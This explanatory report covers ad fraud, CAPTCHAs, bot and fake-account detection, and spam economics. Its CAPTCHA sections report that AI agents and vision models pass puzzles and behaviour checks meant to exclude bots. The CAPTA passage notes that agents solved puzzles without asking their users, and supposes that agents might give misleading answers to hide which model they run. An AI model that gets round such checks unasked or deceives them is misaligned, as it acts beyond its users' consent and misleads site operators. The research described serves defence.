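Adalytics, a company that analyses ad records for advertisers, published such a test in March 2025, titled *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. It used records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes, such as research and security, so every visit was known to come from a bot. One of the three announces itself as a bot on each visit and has been on the industry's standard list since 2013.

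Adalytics found that thousands of brands, including the US Navy and other customers of verification companies, had ads served to these bots over at least five years. It also found that a tool from Integral Ad Science, one of those companies, had labelled 17% of visits by declared bots and 77% of visits by undeclared bots as human. In some cases the tool correctly identified a bot but an ad loaded anyway, so a better detector alone would not have solved the problem. Other sites, including Reuters, blocked visitors that declared themselves to be bots.

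DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* called the findings inaccurate and said that Adalytics had misrepresented how verification companies handle this traffic. The dispute is partly about whether advertisers paid. An ad can load for a bot without the advertiser paying if someone later removes the view from the bill. Adalytics accepts that this may have happened in some cases, but says that records from several advertisers show they were charged. AdExchanger spoke to more than a dozen people in the industry for *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, and all of them agreed that such bots are among the easiest to spot.

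The test is good evidence that filters miss bots, because the visitors were indisputably bots. It is of little use for estimating the total amount of fraud, and Adalytics makes no claim about that total or about who was at fault. The test also had no human visitors, so it couldn't measure false positives.

### Do intermediaries gain from fraud they miss?

An exchange or search engine that takes a share of each payment also earns money from fake views and clicks. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that the market would correct this by itself, because advertisers would pay less for clicks once they realised that some were bad. *Click Fraud*, a 2009 paper by Wilbur and Zhu, uses a model to show when that is true.

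Two advertisers bid for one place beside the search results. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bidder's price for each click. Suppose the lower bidder values the place at V dollars in total, and expects n genuine clicks and r fake ones. Then

lower bid = V / (n + r)

search engine's revenue = (n + r) × V / (n + r) = V.

If V is $80 and there are 80 genuine clicks, the bid is $1. If there are also 20 fake clicks, a fifth of all clicks are fake and the bid falls by a fifth, to 80 cents. The winner pays the search engine $80 either way.

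This no longer holds when advertisers don't know how many clicks will be fake. Suppose there will be either no fake clicks or 80, with equal probability. A click is then worth $1 or 50 cents to the lower bidder, so he bids the average, 75 cents. (He could afford this because he would limit his budget to 80 clicks.) If the winner values the place at $200, he does better without a limit, and pays 75 cents each for an average of 120 clicks. The search engine now earns $90, $10 more than it would without fraud.

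If the two advertisers value the place about equally, the winner also limits its budget. When the budget runs out, the loser gets the place almost for free, so winning is worth less and both bid less, and fraud costs the search engine money. Wilbur and Zhu conclude that a search engine has good reason to fight fraud where bidding is competitive, but may gain by tolerating some where one advertiser dominates, for instance in searches for its own brand name.

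Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, better filtering benefits search engines, publishers and advertisers, so search engines have an incentive to invest in it. Neither model shows what any company did.

Even when advertisers discount their bids correctly, honest publishers bear the loss. If a fifth of all views are fake and buyers can't tell which, they pay a fifth less for every view, and honest publishers lose a fifth of their income. White Ops and ANA made this point in 2014 and added that the loss pushes honest publishers to buy traffic too. A publisher who does so barely affects the overall price, because the site is one of thousands. Discounts are harder to get right for display and video ads than for search ads, since advertisers can often trace a sale to a click but seldom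 to a view.

### Why the trend remains uncertain

A detector's count depends on how many bots there are and how many of them it recognises. The measured fall in video fraud from 22% to 14% could mean that about a third of the bots disappeared, or that just as many remained and the detector had begun to miss about a third of them. For machine-written spam, researchers could estimate a detector's errors using emails from before ChatGPT. There is no similar collection of ad views that everyone agrees were human, and bots can more easily go undetected in ad formats that don't allow a full test.

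Estimates of total losses vary accordingly. Adalytics cites a 2019 Juniper Research estimate of $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year. That is more than three times White Ops' figure for the same year, though White Ops left out search and social media. The estimates differ so much that the published figures could fit a stable fraud rate, a slow decline or repeated cycles.

AI agents also make the definition of an invalid view less clear. If an agent compares prices for a customer and an ad loads on the page, the viewer is a program, but the customer may still buy something. Two detectors could record the same events but classify the view differently, one as valid and the other as invalid.

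Wilbur and Zhu proposed that a neutral third party should audit search engines' detectors, because a search engine can't publish its detection methods without helping fraudsters evade them. Accounting firms do carry out yearly audits for the industry's accreditation body, the Media Rating Council. But the company seeking accreditation pays for the audit, and the council had accredited Integral Ad Science, DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security to detect sophisticated bots. A stronger test would be to send a secret mixture of real people and known bots through the same ads every year, and publish how often the detectors mistook people for bots and bots for people.

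## Bots and fake accounts: CAPTCHAs, benchmarks and platform reports

A website can test visitors before giving them accounts, whereas ad-fraud detectors have to work in the background. For about two decades, the test was usually a CAPTCHA puzzle. Programs now solve many common CAPTCHAs at least as well as people do, which makes CAPTCHAs the clearest case of a defence that attackers have overtaken. Long before programs could do this, attackers got past CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them.

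### Distorted text, image grids and invisible scores

The first CAPTCHAs asked the visitor to type distorted letters. By 2014 programs could read these with over 99% accuracy, as Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) recount in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. Many websites switched to photo grids, in which the visitor clicks every picture that contains, say, a bus. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the best known of these. Other sites adopted small games, such as turning an object until it faces the right way. According to *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), designers gave up letters when programs learned to read them, and turned to games when programs learned to recognise objects.

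Google's reCAPTCHA v3 works like a spam filter, with a score and a threshold, and shows no puzzle. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour. The website's owner sets the threshold.

A spam filter has to recognise new messages written by attackers. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, since the defender makes up new puzzles and the attacker's program has to recognise what they show. Recognition is usually harder than making something new, and Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that this favoured the defender. They tested a program written to read reCAPTCHA's text puzzles. It solved 30% of those from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. Within weeks of a blog post that revealed the program, reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again, and the program's author did not produce a version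 that could read the new ones.

### Paying people to solve the puzzles

By then most attackers had little use for such software, because they could pay people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight commercial solving services and signed up as workers at two. A customer's program sent the service a picture of the puzzle, a worker typed the answer, and the program received it after a median of 14 seconds. Most of the services got 86% to 89% right, and the cheapest charged $1 per 1,000 puzzles. Workers had earned as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007, but by 2010 a typical offer was 75 cents, because the services had shifted recruitment from Eastern Europe to poorer countries in Asia.

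Software could hardly compete with people working at those wages. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of puzzles. At 50 cents per 1,000, the same money buys 20 million correct answers from people, and the program would need over 65 million attempts to match that. Long before then, the defender would notice the unusual number of wrong answers and change the puzzle. The owner of one solving service told the researchers he had tried software and found it a waste of time.

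New kinds of puzzle didn't delay the workers for long. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle on one of its sites in which visitors had to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later a solving service added the puzzle to its list at double the usual price.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as a cost to the attacker. They cite an estimate that spam advertising pills earned about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs, a spammer has to send about 100 messages from a new email account to recover the price of one solution. The CAPTCHA therefore gives the provider until about the hundredth message to close the account before it becomes profitable. For anything worth more than a fraction of a cent to the attacker, such as a ticket to a popular concert, a CAPTCHA alone makes almost no difference.

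### When programs overtook people

Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites used, and compared their performance with that of the best programs other researchers had described.

| CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
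| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | – | 5.3 | 96% |

The table is somewhat unfair to people. The programs' results come from separate papers, some using older versions of the puzzles. The human figure for distorted text measures how often people agreed with each other, and ignoring capitalization raises it to between 73% and 93%. The checkbox figure appears to be the share of people Google let through without an image puzzle. Even with these corrections, people don't have a clear lead in any row.

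A year later Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their program solved 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's image CAPTCHAs, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. The 100% means that the program always got through eventually, though it often had to solve several puzzles in a row. People often did too, and the researchers found no significant difference in the number of puzzles each had to solve. That number depended more on the visitor's history, because Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing data. When the program kept returning from the same network address, it faced about 200 puzzles on its 21st attempt before the researchers stopped the run.

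Plesner and colleagues trained their program on about 14,000 labelled pictures from 13 categories, so Google could have set it back by adding a category. Adding one would now do much less, because free, general-purpose vision models can recognise whatever object a puzzle specifies without extra training. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used such models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. In 2010 defenders had an advantage because each new puzzle cost the attacker another $10,000 in programming, but that cost is now close to zero for puzzles that only require recognising what is in a photograph.

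The models got only 58% of one type of puzzle exactly right and 43.5% of the other. But reCAPTCHA tolerates small mistakes and offers another puzzle after a failure. A program that succeeds 43.5% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, so the success rate on a single puzzle can make a CAPTCHA look much safer than it is.

Free software has changed the attacker's costs less than one might expect. At the average session length, one laptop could pass about 830 CAPTCHAs a day. At the lowest 2010 price, human workers would have solved that many for about 83 cents.

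### Puzzles designed to stop AI agents

AI agents that can look at a page, click and drag have also learned to solve the newer game-like puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 kinds of interactive CAPTCHA and found them far below people. *CaptchaMind* (2026) puts the best result on that benchmark at around 40%. By February 2026, about nine months after the benchmark appeared, Liu and colleagues found leading models solving 80% to 100% of some of the existing puzzles, including one in which the visitor swaps two squares to complete a line. (They name only a few kinds, so the average over all 20 may have been lower.)

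Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around things that agents do badly, such as following movement over time or judging depth from shadows. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, and the best model solved 5.9%. Part of that gap comes from the selection method, because the researchers kept a kind of puzzle only if one model, Gemini 3 Flash, had failed more than 70% of a trial set. But models from other companies did just as badly, so the weakness was not specific to Gemini 3 Flash.

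They argue that attacking these puzzles would be ruinously expensive. That was true of GPT-5.2, which cost about $3,100 to run for what its scores imply were eight correct answers, or $390 each. It was much less true of Gemini 3 Flash, which cost $6.50 for the whole run and solved 3.2% of 519 puzzles, or about 40 cents per correct answer. A website could still block a program that fails 30 times for every success.

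However, an attacker can also hire people to solve the puzzles. Each puzzle takes about two and a half times as long as the ones workers were solving in 2010, so at that year's prices an answer might cost 0.3 cents. No matter how well a puzzle is designed, if people can solve it but programs can't, an attacker pays at most the price of a person's time.

Another approach is to check how the visitor solves the puzzle as well as the answer. In *HLL* (2026), Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on puzzles in a simulated browser. When only the answer counted, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% over ten kinds of puzzle. For eight of those kinds, the test could also require plausible clicks and drags. With that requirement, Claude's average on the eight fell from 88% to 24%, and the best result was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four months later, in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026),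 Song, Peng and colleagues reached 80% on a similar test with a newer model and additional software. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but AI systems seem to be getting better quickly at passing behaviour checks.

### Why puzzles survive as a fallback

Website operators hesitate to drop the puzzles and block every visitor with a low score, because a low score often belongs to a real person who has a new computer, deletes cookies or browses privately. A puzzle gives such people another way to get in, much as Androutsopoulos and colleagues' filter let the sender of a blocked message try again at a private address.

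This safety net also lets bots through. Suppose the invisible score flags 95% of bots and sends them to an image puzzle, which they pass 92.6% of the time, the rate in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's test. The website then stops only about 7% of all the bots that arrive. Improving the score so that it flags every bot would raise this to 7.4%, while making the puzzle harder would keep out more real people. In a trial by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants gave up before finishing a series of ten CAPTCHAs. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to give up as those who had signed up only to solve them.

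CAPTCHAs test what a visitor can do, but AI has made ability a poor guide to who is human, so some websites check what the visitor has instead. They may send a code to a phone number, which costs an attacker more to obtain than a CAPTCHA answer. Google was doing this in 2010 for people who opened several accounts from one address. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let a phone or computer prove to a website that it is a genuine device without revealing whose it is. Phones are harder to copy than CAPTCHA answers, though an attacker can still buy real ones and have programs operate them.

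### Social bots that older detectors missed

Once a bot has an account, the platform has to find it by its behaviour. Twitter used to share its data freely with researchers, so most public research is about Twitter bots.

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) compared old and new Twitter bots. The older ones posted the same links repeatedly from nearly empty profiles. The newer ones had photographs, biographies and ordinary-looking posts, and only occasionally promoted a politician or a product. Paid labellers recognised about 91% of the old bots but only 24% of the new ones. BotOrNot, a popular academic detector, missed most of the new bots in one of two tests, and Twitter had left most of them active.

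Methods that compared accounts with each other did much better. A single bot can look like a person, but bots that run the same program tend to post, reply and repost in similar sequences, which real people rarely do. To hide the similarity, the operator has to make every account behave differently, which is more work than filling in a profile.

It is less clear that the new bots had evolved to escape detection. They came from a few campaigns whose operators and purposes differed from those of the older bots, so they may differ partly because they were different kinds of bot. Comparisons of old and new spam in archives have the same weakness.

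### Why high benchmark scores did not carry over

Researchers soon built detectors that scored almost perfectly on these and other collections of labelled accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) explain why these scores meant little. They found that very simple rules did nearly as well as the complicated detectors on most of the collections. On Cresci and colleagues' data, the number of posts an account had liked was almost enough to tell bots from people. Detectors trained on some collections also did poorly on others, even when trained on several at once.

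The cause was how people had assembled the collections. Suppose a researcher buys 1,000 fake followers to use as the bots and picks 1,000 journalists as the humans. A detector can separate the two groups perfectly by learning that journalists post a lot. It will then misclassify people who rarely post as bots, and bots that post often as people. Testing it on other accounts from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, because the two groups differ in the same way there.

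The new bots escaped older detectors and most human judges, but a detector trained on labelled examples could pick them out using a single count. This suggests that they escaped the older detectors because they lacked the particular signs those detectors had learned, not because they were nearly indistinguishable from people. Retraining would have caught these bots, but not necessarily those in the next campaign.

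In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer (formerly BotOrNot) on accounts known to belong to bots or to people, including politicians. Its scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and they changed over the months of the study, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and a person another.

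Such errors matter most when researchers use a detector to estimate how many bots there are. If 5% of accounts are bots, and the detector catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people, it will flag 8.75% of all accounts, and more than half of those will be people. If the share of bots is the same among accounts in another language, but the detector wrongly flags 10% of people, it will flag 13.5% of those accounts, and a researcher might conclude that bots are much more common in that language. The correction that Hao and colleagues used for machine-written spam would help, but it requires reliable error rates for the accounts being studied, and Botometer's error rates were unstable and differed between languages.

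Outside researchers have since lost much of their access. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and Botometer stopped scoring new activity. Most of what the public can learn about fake accounts now comes from the platforms.

### Facebook's fake accounts

Every quarter, Meta publishes the number of fake accounts it removed from Facebook and an estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake. It removed 583 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2018, 2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2019 and 426 million in the first quarter of 2023. The 2019 figure was almost as large as the number of people who used Facebook each month. The estimated share of fake accounts varied much less, mostly staying between 3% and 5%.

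Removal counts are a poor measure of how many fake accounts people encounter. Facebook deletes most fake accounts within minutes of registration, before they count as active, and one attacker with a simple script can add hundreds of millions to the total. If that attacker gives up, removals fall sharply even though nothing has changed for users. The estimated share of active accounts that are fake is the better measure, and it is a fairly stable outcome under the definition used for fraud rates.

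Meta estimates the share of active accounts that are fake by having reviewers examine a sample. The estimate depends on what share of the fakes the reviewers recognise. If 6.25% of accounts are fake and reviewers recognise 80% of them, the estimate is 5%. If attackers then make more convincing fakes, so that 10% of accounts are fake and reviewers recognise only half, the estimate is still 5%. Meta's reviewers presumably do better than the 24% that Cresci and colleagues' judges achieved, because they can see data those judges could not. But Meta has no independent list of fake accounts to test them against.

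Meta also decides what counts as fake. For example, it has classed a second account belonging to the same real person as a duplicate and estimated duplicates separately. In 2022, Elon Musk tried to abandon his purchase of Twitter and disputed the company's statement that under 5% of its daily users were fake or spam accounts. Each side could produce a different number by sampling different accounts and using a different definition. A steady estimate is good evidence that the kinds of fake account a platform recognises aren't becoming more common, but it can't show whether other kinds are increasing.

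*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the detectors behind these figures. An attacker can easily change a fake account's name, photograph and posts, but changing its connections is much harder. The detector therefore also collects facts about each account's friends and groups, and about their connections in turn, and summarises these facts as averages and similar statistics. For instance, a fake profile may describe a 20-year-old student, while the account's friends have little in common with each other or with a student.

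Training such a detector takes many labelled accounts, but careful human labels are scarce, so the system learns in two stages. It first trains on many rough labels, from automatic rules and users' reports, to learn which patterns tend to go with abuse. It then uses a small number of careful human labels to turn those patterns into a final score.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the system reduced abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what the company's other detectors had achieved. This is the company's own estimate, but the test was harder than most because these accounts had already got past those detectors. The estimate also fits Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' result on disguises that take a lot of effort, since the attacker has to build a believable circle of friends for every account.

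### How much web traffic is automated

Bots now make up more than half of web traffic, according to a 2026 report from the security company Imperva that Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite. In Imperva's report for 2024, bots made up 51% of traffic. Harmful bots accounted for 37% of all traffic, and harmless ones, such as those used by search engines and services that check whether a website is working, accounted for 14%.

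Traffic from AI companies' bots has grown quickly. The data company 51Degrees found that AI bots account for 13% of all web traffic, and that visits from bots harvesting content for AI rose more than 60% in a year (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). The security company DataDome found that traffic from AI agents rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, and that Meta accounted for half of all AI bot traffic (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Subtracting the 13% from Imperva's total would not give the share of other bots, because the companies see different websites and distinguish bots from people differently.

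A crawler that copies articles to train a model and an assistant that checks a rail timetable for its user are both AI bots, but a website's owner may want to block the first and welcome the second. DataDome found that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). The requests could come from assistants signing in for customers or from attackers trying stolen passwords, and the count alone doesn't distinguish them.

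DataDome, which sells protection against bots, also sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. A site that lets a harmless visitor read its front page hasn't necessarily failed, since it may check visitors only when they log in or pay. The company also reports that harmful bot traffic is growing faster than human activity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*).

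### Signed agents and proofs of personhood

For most of the history of CAPTCHAs, website owners could treat "bot" and "attacker" as roughly the same thing. The solving services were an early exception, because their workers were people acting for attackers. Software assistants that shop or make bookings for customers are the opposite exception. A perfect test of whether a visitor is human would admit the solving services' workers and block the customers' assistants.

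*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses known bot characteristics, browser checks and machine learning to score how likely a visit is to be automated. Even if the score is accurate, the website's owner may not know what to do with the visitor.

One response is to let honest agents identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme Cloudflare proposed in 2025, the company that runs an agent publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs each request with a matching secret key. The website can then check which company runs the agent, and nobody else can impersonate that company without its secret key. Before this, an agent usually identified itself with a line of text that any program could copy. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

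As with sender authentication in email, a signature shows who is responsible for a visitor but not whether the visitor is harmless. A fraudster could tell a well-known company's agent to try stolen cards. Because the agent's requests are signed, the website could complain to the company, and block the agent if the company did nothing. Attackers who run their own bots will leave them unsigned and make them look like people, who don't sign their requests either. Websites that use signatures to help them admit good bots therefore still need detectors to find bad ones.

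Some agents may also conceal which model they use. *CAPTA* (2026) adapts the CAPTCHA to identify the language model behind an agent from its answers to puzzles. In one test with 28 combinations of agent and model, every agent completed the puzzle without asking its user. Developers who know about such puzzles may teach their agents to refuse them or give misleading answers. The researchers suggest mixing in real CAPTCHAs that the agent must solve to continue, which would make selective refusal harder.

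The opposite approach is to have people prove they are human. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that each person can get only once from a given issuer and can show to websites without revealing who they are. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues something similar to people who let it scan their irises. A website that accepts such credentials could limit each person to one account, whether they use it themselves or through an AI agent.

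People could still rent their credentials to attackers, just as workers sold CAPTCHA answers. But while a worker in 2010 could type about 300 answers an hour, each person has only one credential from each issuer to rent out. If a website permanently bans a credential after abuse, the attacker has to find another person, which would probably cost much more than a tenth of a cent.

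## Inside the attackers' businesses: infiltration studies and shutdowns

Making each attack more expensive deters an attacker only if the attack earns little, and spammers don't publish their finances. Between 2008 and 2013, overlapping teams of researchers, many at the University of California, collected financial data by infiltrating a spam network and buying what spammers and their suppliers sold. In at least one large campaign, sales were so rare that a small change in costs could determine whether the spam was profitable.

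### Counting the sales from 350 million messages

Storm was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators control remotely. Some of the computers sent spam, and others relayed the operators' instructions to them. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became relays. As instructions passed through, the researchers replaced the links in the spam, so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of Storm's online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button returned an error. The researchers counted each click on the button as a sale and took no money. Storm's computers would have sent the same spam through other relays anyway.

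Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the altered instructions covered 347.6 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, for a total of $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages sent. Because the count is so small, the expected number of attempts could plausibly be from about 19 to 40. Some buyers might also have changed their minds or had their cards declined.

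Kanich and colleagues estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of Storm, which implies that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in roughly $7,000 a day and would have brought in $3.5 million a year if it had never paused. An IBM security specialist had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam earned millions of dollars every day.

The researchers also added their own test accounts to the address lists. Only about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. Most buyers therefore probably used providers with weaker filters, and Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective filter. A basic filter at the worst-protected providers could have prevented most of Storm's sales, whereas further improvement at Gmail would have had very little effect on them.

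Storm also sent fake greeting cards that tricked people into installing its software. In one such campaign, the researchers substituted a harmless program, and about one person ran it per 265,000 addresses. That rate was far higher than the rate of sales from pharmacy spam, and could have brought Storm thousands of new computers a day.

### A break-even calculation

A spammer's profit is

messages sent × (share delivered × sales per delivered message × income per sale − cost per message).

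Sponsors of online pharmacies typically paid the spammer 40% to 50% of each sale. At 50%, the spammer's share of the 28 sales was $1,366. Hiring someone to send the messages at the going rate of just under $80 per million would have cost over $25,000. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators probably ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, so their main expense was a few programmers. Suppose the programmers cost $2 per million messages, a figure invented for illustration.

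| | As measured | Delivery falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by mail servers | 82.7 million (23.8%) | 8.3 million (2.4%) |
| Sales per million accepted | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Sales | 28 | 2.8 |
| Revenue | $2,732 | $273 |
| Spammer's half | $1,366 | $137 |
| Cost of sending | $695 | $695 |
| Profit | $671 | −$559 |

The spammer breaks even at a cost of $3.93 per million messages at the measured delivery rate, but at 39 cents if only a tenth as many get through. After that drop, he would have to cut his costs by about 80% just to stop losing money. Even if sending spam were free, he would make only $137, so he would have to send about five times as much to restore his old profit.

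Cheaper writing would hardly help. If writing accounted for 20 cents of the $2 cost, eliminating that expense with a language model would still leave costs at more than four times the income.

Personalising the messages could raise sales instead. In the experiment at a German university, automated personalisation cost three cents a message and multiplied clicks by about 1.8. If Storm's sales had risen by the same factor, personalising a million messages would have added about $3 to the spammer's income and $30,000 to his costs. To break even, personalisation would have to become roughly 9,500 times cheaper, or 95,000 times cheaper once delivery had fallen tenfold.

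Thin margins can explain restraint among people who sell pills by spam, but not among those who forge invoices in business email compromise, where the average reported loss is about $130,000. A fraudster who succeeds once in 10,000 personalised messages spends $300 on messages per success. If delivery falls tenfold, he spends $3,000, which is still a small part of what he steals. Laundering the money probably costs him much more than the messages.

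### Following the money to a few banks

By 2010 most spammers worked on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran the online shops, took the payments and shipped the goods. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of this business would be hardest to replace. For *Click Trajectories*, they collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam. Their software visited the web domains behind more than 98% of those links, and they identified 45 programmes selling drugs, counterfeit software or imitation luxury goods. They tried to place 120 orders. Card issuers authorised 76 of these, and the records showed which bank had taken each payment for the seller.

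Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, weighted by the volume of spam. One of them, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%. The programmes also relied heavily on a few companies to register their web addresses, but a new address could cost under $1 and a new hijacked computer a few cents. By contrast, a new merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, took days or weeks to set up, and the bank could keep money it had held back if something went wrong.

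Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen. This suggests that few banks were willing to take such customers. It could also mean that sellers had little reason to look for other banks, since hardly anyone was yet trying to close their accounts.

### What happened when brand owners pressed the banks

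In late 2011, owners of drug and software brands began to complain systematically about sellers of fakes. In this process, an investigator buys a fake product, the card network identifies the seller's bank, and the bank has to act or risk a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) were already ordering from the same kinds of seller, so they could observe the effect. They completed 429 orders with 40 programmes over about two years and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints.

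In all but a handful of cases, a merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Accounts also disappear for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what happened next in both situations:

| Next order after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at another bank | 45% | 69% |
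| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and in many cases a seller who left could forfeit more than $1 million. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. But complaints barely changed the share of cases in which no later order succeeded. Among software sellers that share was 38% with a complaint and 18% without, while among pharmacies it was 13% and 18%. (The software figure rests on only 16 accounts.)

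The difference is probably due to how persistent the complainants were. One large software company complained about every programme that sold its products, and then about each new account those programmes opened. Banks soon had no reason to accept them as customers. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later reported that all the programmes had closed. This was an exaggeration, since two programmes kept their banks by dropping that company's products and selling other companies' software, which it had no right to complain about.

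Pharmacies faced less thorough pressure and found more ways round it. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints, and others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. About 10% of pharmacy payments were miscategorised in 2010, compared with close to 70% in the last two months of the study. McCoy and colleagues saw payments to both kinds of seller go through 30 banks in total, so the bottleneck was wider than the figure of three banks had suggested.

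Sellers also began to screen their customers to keep out investigators. Some telephoned buyers or demanded a scan of an identity card or prescription. These checks produced false positives, as a bank's do. After one programme started asking new customers for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed.

Some sellers tried taking PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, by all accounts without success. That may not hold today, because many people now own cryptocurrency, and investment scammers and extortionists routinely collect it from victims who would never have used it to buy pills.

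### Buying fake Twitter accounts

Researchers can study attackers' supplies in the same way. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents, and a CAPTCHA answer could account for only about a tenth of a cent of that. Sellers filled 70% of orders within a day, and none raised its price by more than 3 cents during the study. Thomas and colleagues took the steady prices as a sign that Twitter was putting little pressure on the sellers.

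Twitter mostly caught fake accounts when they started to send spam. It eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive, so sellers could stockpile them for months. The sellers registered 79% of the accounts from different network addresses, probably using hijacked computers. CAPTCHAs stopped 92% of the registration attempts that triggered one, but the sellers could keep trying.

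Account prices showed which obstacles raised attackers' costs. Twitter accounts cost an average of 3 cents each, or 4.7 cents with a confirmed email address. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents each, or 45 cents to $1.50 if the seller had verified them with a phone number.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the purchased accounts. The sellers' programs made up names by formula, such as a first name followed by five random letters, and went through the sign-up steps in characteristic ways. The classifier found several million suspected fakes among the previous year's registrations, and Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later they bought another 6,800, and only 54% were immediately suspended, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Put a Dent in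 the Twitter Underground*.

List prices did not rise noticeably, but suspensions made each working account more expensive. At 4 cents per account, a working account costs 40 cents when 90% are suspended and about 9 cents when 54% are. (Sellers who replaced dead accounts bore some of this cost.) The classifier therefore raised the real price tenfold, but most of that increase was gone within two weeks. Thomas and colleagues had warned that the classifier would not stay accurate once sellers adapted, and argued for checking accounts at registration.

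Google (2015) described the same cycle. By studying what sellers need to register accounts in bulk, the company raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30–40%. Attackers who make a few cents from each account would notice such an increase, unlike those who use an account to steal thousands of dollars.

### Two shutdowns: McColo and Rustock

Shutdowns are useful natural experiments because they remove part of the attackers' equipment and leave the filters unchanged. McColo was a California hosting company whose customers included the operators of several of the largest botnets. On 11 November 2008, its internet providers cut it off after the journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence of abuse. Hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected but no longer received instructions, and worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost immediately.

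By Google's count, spam was back to its earlier volume by late March 2009, a little over four months after the shutdown. If the recovery was steady, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. The operators had lost some computers and a convenient host, but they could rebuild because the demand for their services hadn't changed.

Rustock was a botnet of about a million computers. In March 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and, with US marshals, seized its control servers from several American hosting companies. Spam fell by about a third within days, and Rustock never returned.

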